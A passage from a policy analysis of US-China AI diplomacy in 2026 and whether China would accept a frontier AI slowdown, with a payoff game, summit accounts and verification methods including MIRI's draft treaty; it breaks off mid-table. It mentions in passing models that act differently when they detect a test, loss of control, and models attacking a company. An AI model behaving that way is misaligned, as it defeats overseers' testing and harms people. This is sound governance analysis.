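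His argument gives Beijing a reason to want a slowdown that limits automated AI research. Such a limit would restrain American labs more than Chinese ones, because the Americans have better automated researchers. China would gain even more from a rule that made companies wait before using a new model in their own research but let them sell it in the meantime, because Chinese developers could study the model during the wait. By the same reasoning, American labs would be foolish to accept such a rule unless they could stop Chinese developers from copying their models.

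### Racing for superintelligence or for wide use

How much China would lose also depends on what it wants AI for. Gul writes that American companies make moonshot attempts at AGI, while China cares more about practical uses and spreading AI through its economy. The State Council's "AI+" policy fits this description, since it focuses on adoption and sets no goal of building superintelligence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against American export controls, goes further, describing every leading Chinese developer as focused on civilian applications.

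That was an oversimplification even in 2025. According to Daniel Fu's *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (2025), Song-Chun Zhu directs a state-backed program in Beijing whose stated purpose is to develop AGI, though Zhu thinks large language models have drawn too much attention away from basic research. Fu also notes that Chinese companies keep releasing new language models with little commercial use, although national plans favor specialized applications. The state has not visibly objected to Zhipu's plan for a self-training model.

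This evidence suggests that the state mainly wants AI to be widely used, while some companies want to build frontier AI and the state lets them. These aims overlap because an agent that can run an office for a week is useful in every industry, and the methods companies use to build it also bring them closer to automating AI research.

If Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used, it would lose less from a slowdown at the frontier than one might expect. The AI Futures Project's plan would still let companies use most of their computing power to serve customers, so "AI+" could continue almost unchanged. Chinese hospitals and factories still have years of work to do in adopting existing models. But a government that mainly wants to spread AI, and sees it as an ordinary technology, may also see little reason for a treaty against extreme dangers.

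### Doubts about waste and jobs

Some of China's elite already doubt that the country needs more AI. In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that the rush would end in overcapacity and bad debts. Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, which builds its own foundation models, complained in 2023 that building one such model after another was a great waste of resources. Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, pointed out that heavy investment in AI had not raised economy-wide productivity measurably.

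A slowdown could help with this problem, because Beijing could close or merge some of the country's many model developers and present this as a contribution to world safety. But Xi complained about duplication in the provinces, not about the speed of the best labs, and he could cut that duplication without a deal with Washington.

Workers' fear of losing their jobs is harder for the Party to ignore. Cai Fang, a labor economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says the gains from technology do not trickle down into employment and cites the spread of industrial robots. Nie Huihua of Renmin University expects the benefits of AI to go to owners rather than workers. Other experts worry most about migrant laborers and want better unemployment insurance and pensions. Daniel Fu doubts that Xi will provide them, because Xi has said that Western-style welfare makes people lazy.

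These fears don't lead directly to support for a slowdown of frontier AI. Companies replace workers by adopting existing models, and the government tells them to adopt AI under "AI+". A government that wanted to protect jobs would slow adoption, which most slowdown proposals don't restrict. Over several years, though, a frontier slowdown would limit how many kinds of work AI could take over and give the state more time to retrain people.

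Daniel Fu collected these views by November 2025, and some are much older. Models have improved a lot since then, so doubts about whether AI works have probably weakened, while fears about employment have probably grown. Beijing also counts on AI for growth while the rest of the economy is weak. When Fu wrote, AI spending was below 1% of GDP, compared with roughly a third for the troubled property sector, so AI could hardly have made up for property's decline. But officials with few other sources of growth will be reluctant to restrain the fastest-growing one.

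### An illustrative game

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how these gains and losses could combine. China and the United States each choose to slow down or to race. If both slow down, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. If either races, both also lose *c*, the expected harm from a catastrophe (its probability multiplied by the damage it would do). China's result comes first in each cell.

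| | US slows | US races |
|---|---|---|
| **China slows** | 3, 3 | −*c*, 5 − *c* |
| **China races** | 5 − *c*, −*c* | 1 − *c*, 1 − *c* |

If China expects the United States to race, it gets −*c* by slowing down and 1 − *c* by racing. Racing is better by 1, however large *c* is, because American racing already exposes both countries to the catastrophe.

If China expects the United States to slow down, it gets 3 by slowing down too and 5 − *c* by racing, so slowing down is better only when *c* is above 2.

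Racing is always the better choice when *c* is below 2, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is above 2, it is an assurance game. For example, if Beijing would count a catastrophe as a loss of 100, *c* exceeds 2 when racing adds more than two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Beijing's choice depends on Chinese leaders' own estimate of *c*. It might be higher for the Party than for the country, since the Party could lose power in a disaster that China survived.

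Even above the threshold, China needs some confidence that the United States will slow down too. Let *p* be the chance, as Beijing sees it, that it will. China then expects 3*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* from slowing and 4*p* + 1 − *c* from racing, so slowing is better when *p* is greater than 1/(*c* − 1). If *c* is 3, Beijing has to think the United States is more likely than not to comply. If *c* is 5, a chance of just over one in four is enough. Greater fear of catastrophe therefore reduces the trust China needs, but never to zero.

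But China's position differs from that of the United States, so its numbers should differ too. A freeze might keep China in second place, which would reduce the value of a joint slowdown from 3 to 2. Or China might be unlikely to win even if it raced alone, because it lacks chips, which would reduce the value of racing alone from 5 to 3. In each case, *c* must exceed the value of racing alone minus the value of a joint slowdown.

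| China's situation | Joint slowdown | Racing alone, before *c* | *c* must exceed | Confidence needed if *c* is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the US | 3 | 5 | 2 | 33% |
| A freeze locks in second place | 2 | 5 | 3 | 50% |
| China would not win anyway | 3 | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Both of these | 2 | 3 | 1 | 25% |

Being behind can thus make China either less willing to slow down or much more willing. Scott Alexander's supporter of a pause has the third row in mind, and Salib the second. The measurements in this section suggest that the fourth row fits China best, because it is behind, short of chips and likely to stay behind under a freeze. China would need less fear of catastrophe to accept a slowdown in the fourth row than in the first, which gives some support to McGuire's idea that a larger American lead would make Beijing more willing to talk.

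But the United States would also have to be willing to slow down, and it has its own threshold. If American leaders think *c* is 1, they will race whatever China does, and China's best reply would then be to race as well, even in the third row.

### Concessions that would change the numbers

Washington could raise the value of a joint slowdown for China by relaxing its chip controls. If the extra chips were worth 1 to Beijing, they would raise the value of a slowdown that locked China into second place from 2 back to 3, and *c* would only have to exceed 2. But if China could keep the chips after breaking the agreement, they would also raise the value of racing alone from 5 to 6. The difference between racing alone and slowing down would still be 3, so the chips would give China no more reason to keep the agreement.

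Rented computing power avoids this problem because the owner can switch it off. Washington stopped China from renting it in November to contain China, but the same rule would let Washington license rentals for as long as China complied with an agreed slowdown. The Trump administration is divided over chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026), so such a trade is conceivable. For now, though, the administration is tightening controls, and analysts told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new curbs could test the fragile US-China détente.

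Sharing the benefits of AI would work in a similar way. Access to the strongest American models, or to the medicines and materials people discover with them, would be worth a lot to a government that mainly wants AI to be widely used. Washington could also withdraw access to a model, though not to a published discovery. To accept access to the models, Beijing would have to let Chinese companies depend on foreign technology that its censors do not control, and it might well refuse.

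Penalties would reduce what China gains by racing alone. If the United States could credibly threaten tariffs that lowered China's payoff by 2, racing alone would be worth 3 instead of 5. But threats risk confirming the suspicion that safety is a pretext for containing China.

Another way is to limit how much China would lose if it slowed down and the United States cheated. In the game that outcome is worth 0 before *c*. If China could spot the cheating early and resume its own work, it might be worth 0.5. With *c* at 3 and the other numbers as in the first table, early detection would lower the confidence Beijing needs from one half to one third, even if nobody could prevent cheating.

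ISS African Futures wants a more radical change and argues that near-parity is probably a condition for any agreement, as it was with nuclear weapons. The history supports this only in part. When Washington and Moscow signed the test ban in 1963, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. They first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when the two arsenals were much closer in size. Letting China catch up would presumably make a joint slowdown more attractive to China, but it would make one less attractive to the United States, which might then be the one to refuse.

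### What the game leaves out

In the game, the second country to race adds nothing to the danger. If its racing raised both countries' expected losses by more than 1, it would do better to slow down even if its rival raced. That is more likely to be true of the country with the stronger models, so it is a better argument for American restraint than for Chinese restraint.

The game is also played only once, but governments could renew or abandon a slowdown every few months. Suppose *c* is 1, so racing is always the better choice in a single round. A country that broke the agreement would get 4 instead of 3 in the first round, but if the other then raced too, it would get 0 instead of 3 in every later round. Fear of losing those later gains can keep both countries in an agreement even when neither fears a catastrophe much. That fear is not enough if a few months of racing would give one side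 a lead that the other could never close, which is what believers in recursive self-improvement expect.

Real slowdowns can also be partial, and each "player" is a government overseeing many companies. Gul counts dozens of Chinese developers that can build competitive models, but only three American companies that compete at the frontier. A deal would therefore have to bind more organizations in China, although most lack the chips for the largest training runs.

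The most dangerous omission is the option to attack instead of slowing down or racing. The Cairo Review's essay warns that a government that believed its rival was about to reach AGI might attack the rival's training data centers or, in China's case, move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. A country falling further behind might then have to choose between an agreement and an attack, in which case a joint slowdown would be worth far more than 3 to both sides.

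## What the two governments have agreed and refused

Each government can see what the other has signed, offered and turned down, but doesn't know how much the other fears an AI catastrophe. Since 2023 the two have endorsed several general statements about AI risk and agreed to set up one alert channel, but neither has publicly offered to slow its AI development.

### Declarations and talks before 2026

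In November 2023, at Britain's AI safety summit, China and the United States joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration. It said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", on purpose or by accident, and named unintended problems of control as one cause. The signatories promised to study the risks together but set no limits on AI development. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China, signed a statement saying they would identify thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. Such thresholds could one day trigger a slowdown, so China's refusal to sign in Seoul is more informative about whether it would accept one than its signature at Bletchley.

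A week before the Seoul summit, the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva. This was the meeting of American technical experts and Chinese diplomats that McGuire criticized. The Americans said publicly that they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance. The two governments announced no agreement and held no second round while Biden was president.

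When Xi and Biden met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed in a one-sentence statement that people would always control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that promise, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. The Chinese and American governments both included the commitment in their own accounts of the Lima meeting. Neither had to give up anything by agreeing, since neither is known to have planned to hand that decision to a machine.

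After Trump returned to office in 2025, the United States became more reluctant than China to join international agreements on AI. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on AI at the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain refused. That September Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. China gave up little by signing the Paris statement, though, because it barely mentioned extreme dangers and placed no limits on the countries that signed.

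### The Beijing summit and the reported pause

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two meetings, alongside tariff cuts and an extended trade truce. On AI, the Beijing summit mainly produced a plan to keep talking, which led to the dialogue in September.

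In the same month as the Beijing summit, The Economist reported that Chinese diplomats had floated the idea of a pause. If they did, Bessent's later claim that "the Chinese won't pause" was too confident, because Chinese officials had raised the idea themselves. But diplomats often mention an idea to see how the other side reacts, and their government can disown it afterwards. Beijing does not appear to have formally proposed a pause. Between the report and the September agreement, the Chinese foreign ministry called the American debate about slowing down "fear-mongering", and neither government's published account of the agreement mentions a pause. The report is a reason to ask Beijing directly whether it would accept a pause, but it isn't evidence that Beijing would agree or refuse.

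In July, Xi gave his speech about keeping AI under human control at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Center for American Progress describes the organization as Beijing's response to Pax Silica, the Trump administration's grouping of countries around the AI supply chain. The Chinese organization offers developing countries training and technology they want, and China can lead it without limiting its own developers. A slowdown would have to involve the United States, so an organization that competes with an American one is an unlikely place to negotiate it.

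### The state broadcaster's two conditions

A CCTV post from around the end of August was the nearest thing to a public Chinese negotiating position, and many observers took it to be Beijing's terms for the September talks. Because CCTV is a state broadcaster and not a ministry, Beijing could test the terms without committing itself to them.

CCTV first asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. Both sides would find this difficult, because any definition would also settle part of their dispute over chip controls, which Washington defends as a security measure and Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back. Bessent blurred the distinction again in November when he said, according to AsiaOne, that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. CCTV also blurred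 it by attacking Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, in the same post.

The other condition was that Washington must first prove that any rules are "equally effective against its own companies". CCTV wanted investigations and outside audits, and it wanted companies like Anthropic to publish some of their internal rules.

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of this condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Under a June 2 executive order, the administration has also been running what the think tank calls a secret licensing system for frontier models. The system exempts Chinese open-weight models, so at the time of writing those models faced fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones.

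That argument is only partly convincing, because CCTV asked for rules that outsiders could see, and a foreign government can't check a secret system. The White House accord of September 29 helps more. If six large companies do hire outside auditors by the end of December, Beijing will find it harder to say that Washington is asking China for something it won't ask of its own firms.

The think tank also quotes a Chinese proposal, apparently from the same post, for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. The proposal goes further than the alert channel the two governments later agreed on, because joint testing would require each side to reveal something about its models to the other, and "possible regulation" could include a limit on building them. This is the most promising public wording from the Chinese side, and the obvious American reply would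 have been to ask what Beijing meant by regulation.

The American proposal was milder. Reuters reported before the talks that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had suggested that American and Chinese labs "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. The Center for American Progress considered self-policing inadequate after the summer's incidents. The proposal also would not have addressed the demand for outside audits, which is hard to reconcile with self-policing.

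### The September dialogue and the incident channel

The talks took place in New York on September 20, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American one. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devotes one sentence to AI and doesn't report what either side said. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as calling it the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The ministry needed that qualification because the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva.

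The advantage of putting AI in the trade talks is that He Lifeng and Bessent have direct access to Xi and Trump, which the diplomats in Geneva lacked. But He Lifeng is not responsible for AI regulation or science policy, and trade negotiators have to divide their attention between AI and issues such as soybeans and tariffs. Trade talks also make it easy for either side to treat a safety measure as a favor and expect a concession in return.

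Days later, at the Washington summit, Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and State Council texts, which match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" rather than AI and promises the next exchange "by" rather than "in" November. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese government evidently did not consider itself bound to use it, since its official news agency also announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026).

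The disagreement over the name is harmless in itself, but the American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", can give the false impression of a negotiation about machines far more capable than people. The dialogue covers AI in general.

Bessent had made the incident channel his priority in New York. Its purpose is clear, but Berkowitz notes that neither government has explained which incidents are serious enough to report or what a report would contain. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

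Whether the channel could have helped this summer depends on these details. OpenAI's models attacked a company based in the United States, so an official might have seen no reason to tell Beijing. Anthropic took more than three months to disclose its earliest case, and a government can't warn another about an incident its own companies haven't reported to it or noticed. The two countries also have a poor record with hotlines. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. According to CBS News, Trump and Xi also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, which suggests they know about the problem.

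Beijing stayed committed to the dialogue after the summit. On September 28, when asked whether the new dialogue was enough for governing AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel and added that China was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). His ministry had made its "fear-mongering" remark two weeks earlier. China was therefore rejecting the American argument for a slowdown while accepting meetings about AI risk.

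### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi next met on November 19, on the sidelines of a summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the two leaders' positions as opposites. That description is fair but incomplete, because each man also said things that day that fit the other's position.

In his speech to the summit, Trump called AI almost completely good, with "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully. Reports differ on his next sentence. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on the White House press pool, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) ("Trump Opposes 'Globalist Regulation' of AI at the APEC Summit in China") says he opposed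 "globalist" regulation. In both versions he adds that he won't allow such regulation. "Robust" and "globalist" sound similar, so somebody may have misheard. The difference matters because Trump could still make a deal with Xi if he opposes only globalist rules, but opposing all robust rules would prevent him from signing anything that would slow AI down.

Xi told the same audience that AI was an engine of growth and urged APEC members to use more of it and let data cross borders more easily. He raised the question of control only in his meeting with Trump, where he said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In September he had asked Trump to help prevent the misuse and abuse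 of AI, a concern about how people use it. The November wording is closer to what American researchers fear, but it repeats the general language of his July speech and contains no proposal.

Later that day Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI and that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article also reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence, but that is probably just Trump's name for AI.

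The next day Bessent announced an agreement on military AI, but he described its scope in two ways. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then described a ban on autonomy for "major military actions". A drone that picks one target might break the first rule but not the second. Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions neither this agreement nor the minimum guardrails. By contrast, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons appeared in both governments' accounts, so each can hold the other to it.

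| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, September 20 | Bessent concentrated on creating an incident channel | The sides held a first AI dialogue within the trade talks; no details |
| Washington, September 23–25 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, next exchange by November; a channel for incidents | An "AI" dialogue, next exchange in November; a channel for incidents |
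| Shenzhen, November 19 | Both leaders want "minimum guardrails" and people involved in military decisions | Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control; Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation |

The two governments' accounts agree most closely where officials negotiated a text in advance. They apparently did not do so for the Shenzhen meeting, and the two governments described it differently. Xi may well have signalled agreement to Trump's minimum guardrails. But if Washington later accused China of breaking them, Beijing could reply that neither it nor Trump had ever said what they were.

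Washington gave least on chips. Three days before the meeting it announced the new restrictions on renting and exporting advanced processors, and Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, would remain the best that China could buy with a license. He also said China was ordering few of them because it wants to build its own. He has an interest in making the controls look harmless, but if he is right, offering more H200s would secure less Chinese restraint than Americans might hope. Beijing would presumably want better chips or the equipment to make them, which Washington is much less willing to sell.

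### The November round

The round of talks due in November was meant to address the substantive issues. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that on November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A week later, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the talks had still not taken place.

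No public report appears to confirm that the round took place. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the round, since Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Either way, there has been no public result on testing. When Bessent listed the trip's achievements, he cited the military agreement. If the two governments did miss the one date they had set, for an exchange that limits neither of them, they are some way from agreeing to limits on development. A missed date would not prove bad faith, because governments postpone meetings for many reasons, and Washington was busy with the chip rules and the Nvidia scandal.

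### Which government has been the greater obstacle

Which government refused has depended on what it was asked to accept. In 2024 Washington wanted specific commitments and Beijing was reluctant. China stayed out of the Seoul statement, used the Geneva talks to complain about export controls, and in September declined to endorse an international blueprint for military AI that the United States and about 60 other countries supported. Since 2025 the Trump administration has refused more, and more openly. It has rejected the Paris statement and UN-led governance, and Trump has said he won't allow regulation that stifles AI.

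Washington has also refused a slowdown more clearly than Beijing has. Bessent and Trump have both spoken against one, while Beijing has dismissed a debate among private Americans rather than an offer from the US government. The United States also has more to restrain, because its companies build the strongest models.

Beijing might not have agreed even if Washington had been willing. China has been able to look cooperative without giving up much. It asks for governance through the UN, where agreement is slow and the United States objects, and it asks for "coordination" without saying what anyone should stop doing. Xi could embarrass Trump by proposing a joint limit on automated AI research, which the American labs have asked for, but there is no sign that he did so at either of his two summits since the labs' open letter. Washington seems to have been the greater obstacle since 2025, but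 it has also spared Beijing from having to reveal its own position.

### What people expect next

People who follow the talks closely expect modest results. At a Brookings Institution event on October 6, Sheehan said the best near-term result might be something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He wanted the governments to compare methods for testing for loss of control, catching models that behave differently when they detect a test, and building secure test environments. He also hoped for a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, thought the November meeting could feasibly produce both. Chan would start with "selective sharing" of information about incidents, some of it already public,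 and gradually share more.

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at the same event whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said. He argued that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such a negotiation needs, so he would discuss standards, principles and guidelines instead. McGuire reaches a similar conclusion but blames China's attitude to arms control, which may take a crisis to change. Joint testing could supply some of the data that Lewis says is missing.

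None of the three speakers gave a probability or a date for an agreement to slow AI down, and even Chan's hopes for November now look slightly optimistic. The dialogue has no publicly known second round, and the channel has no published rules. Chan has a good reason to want official talks to continue despite limited results, because Chinese officials and experts can't engage at all without a "green light from the top", which Xi has now given.

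Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on January 10, so AI may again get only a sentence or two. It would be better for them to set a date for the next dialogue, or for both governments to publish a definition of "minimum guardrails" in the same words, than to express shared interest again.

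## Whether a slowdown could be verified and enforced

Even if the two governments published an agreement in identical words, each would have to check that the other was keeping it. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua CISS, argues that cooperation should come before trust. He points out that during the Cold War, Washington and Moscow used seismic sensors, satellites and on-site inspections so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions. Whether the same approach would work for AI depends on what inspectors would have to see, and on whether either country would let them.

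### What inspectors would have to check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that anything powerful enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. Governments would have to prevent people from acquiring such capacity outside the control system, find any that is already outside it, and keep the rest from leaving it.

For AI, this capacity consists mainly of chips, which makes verification easier. Frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could therefore start counting chips as they leave the factory, though they would have to do this in Chinese factories too, because China's chip industry is growing.

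Inspectors would need to see more for some kinds of slowdown than for others. Anyone can tell whether a company has released a model, so a delay in releases is easy to check. If companies switched off their training chips, cameras and electricity meters would show it. A halt to training that lets companies keep serving customers is harder to check, because inspectors have to tell inference from training. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions, so MIRI suggests connecting the inference chips with cables too slow for training.

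The milder proposals need the closest inspection. Inspectors would have to know what every large job is for to check that a company spends only 5% of its compute on improving capabilities, and which model the company's researchers are using to check a waiting period like Anthropic's. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims that outsiders might test: that certain chips are only running inference, that they are running a particular approved model, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo builds equipment for such tests, so it has a commercial interest in their success.

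Automated research is the hardest thing to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, few enough for governments to track. But AI systems can be copied at will, and running one takes far fewer chips than training it. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project needs chips but hardly any scientists who might reveal it.

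### Which methods exist now

Scher, who works at MIRI, catalogs 28 verification methods. Some, such as espionage, are long established, while others exist only as prototypes. The table lists the main ones.

| What to check | Method | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | Satellite images, heat, power lines | Works now for sites of roughly 10,000 chips or more |
| Stocks of chips | Registration, sales records, counts by inspectors | Possible now, but no international register exists |
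| Chips entering or leaving a known site | Jointly monitored gates and cameras | Feasible in under two years |
| What the chips are computing | Recording network traffic, rerunning samples of the work | Pilots under way |
| The same, reported by the chip itself | Tamper-resistant meters and off switches | Needs years of development |
| Automated research | Software that screens code and models' outputs | Companies screen their own traffic; nobody can yet prove to outsiders that the screening covers everything |
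| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | Available now, with uncertain results |

The largest data centers are hard to hide because they use so much power. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. A site that size needs large transmission lines, which even commercial satellites can photograph. MIRI suggests visiting every aluminum smelter, since smelters use comparable amounts of power and a government could convert one into a hidden data center.

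Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors monitored the exits of former missile factories and could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, large vehicles as they left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes monitoring the exits of data centers in the same way. It rates this as highly feasible because data centers' existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them.

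Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. Rewards can encourage whistleblowers. America's financial regulator pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. But whistleblowing would work better in the United States than in China, where informants run much greater risks. Offering asylum to an informant's family would help only if the family could leave China. The United States would therefore have to rely more on satellites and spies than China would.

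Estimates of how long it would take to develop hardware that reports on itself range from two years to eight or more, and even two years is a long time in frontier AI. MIRI cites a 2024 study that estimated two to five years for chips that could resist a competent government afraid of being caught. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates six to eight years or more for the mechanisms a multilateral treaty would need, which it calls the least mature but the most reliable.

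In the meantime, engineers are trying to observe chips from outside. Amodo is building a pilot system that records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200s and recomputes some of the work to check whether the results match what the operator declared. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such methods and publishes the results, including the failures. These trials are small, and neither company has shown that its methods work across a commercial data center whose owner wants to cheat.

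Two rival governments would also have to agree on whose equipment to use for checking, since either could hide a back door in its own. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all data entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still not be able to tell from the record whether the agreement allows the cluster's work.

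Chinese and Western researchers are beginning to study verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They do not claim the methods are ready, and they want more testing and more contact with officials and companies before anyone settles on an arrangement that both countries could accept.

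### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025, shows how a complete treaty could use these methods. MIRI admits that many of the numbers are guesses.

The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a strict limit, since DeepSeek used about three times as much to train its V3 model in 2024. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would see all the code and data and allow only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that existed before the treaty. MIRI added this rule because 50 to 100 models were already over the main limit by mid-2025 and anyone could download many of them.

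Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a registered facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all clusters above that size, although under MIRI's timetable they would not finish registering the smallest until the second year. They would update the register every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and destroy old ones only under supervision. Companies would still own their chips and could run existing models on them. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

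MIRI's draft agreement would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, with fewer foreigners inside. Neither country's military would accept an agreement without this exception, but the exempted sites would also be an obvious place for a government to cheat.

An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the system by consensus. This undermines the strongest inspection power in the treaty. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only if the whole council approved, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. MIRI modeled this power on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but blocking such an inspection under that convention takes three-quarters of a much larger council. The simplest fix would be to let either country trigger an inspection on its own. Even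 that might not be enough, because no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention, according to Scher.

The penalties have the same flaw. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. After that, the council could require more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. But the accused country would sit on the council, and the rules don't bar a member from judging its own case.

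MIRI's proposed agreement would therefore also let each country act alone. A country with credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence could start with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the data center. The other parties would promise not to treat this as aggression. Enforcement between great powers does ultimately depend on force, but it is hard to imagine Xi or an American president promising not to retaliate for an attack on his own territory.

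A country could leave the agreement after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters first. MIRI concedes that such rules are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. MIRI suggests that parties could go further by installing switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or putting important data centers in third countries.

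Part of the draft is also out of date. In 2025, MIRI thought the plan would work if governments adopted it immediately, partly because the models available that August did not seem capable enough to speed up AI research much. METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that newer models can. A halt that began now would have to control what people do with existing models as well as prevent the training of new ones, and MIRI considers that much harder to verify.

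### What 16 chips could do

We can test whether the limit of 16 unregistered chips makes sense by estimating their combined computing power. If each chip performs an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 chips together perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

- To reach 10²² FLOP, they need 10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days.
- To reach 10²⁴ FLOP, they need 100 times as long, about 1,800 days or five years.

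MIRI's own figures are 7.3 days and two years because it assumes that each chip performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, half the chip's top speed with 8-bit numbers. The slower speed is about 40% of the chip's top speed with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. On either assumption, someone with 16 hidden chips could reach the monitoring threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the banned level.

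Larger hidden clusters are a more serious problem.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁴ each | MIRI's time | How hard MIRI thinks they are to find |
|---|---|---|---|
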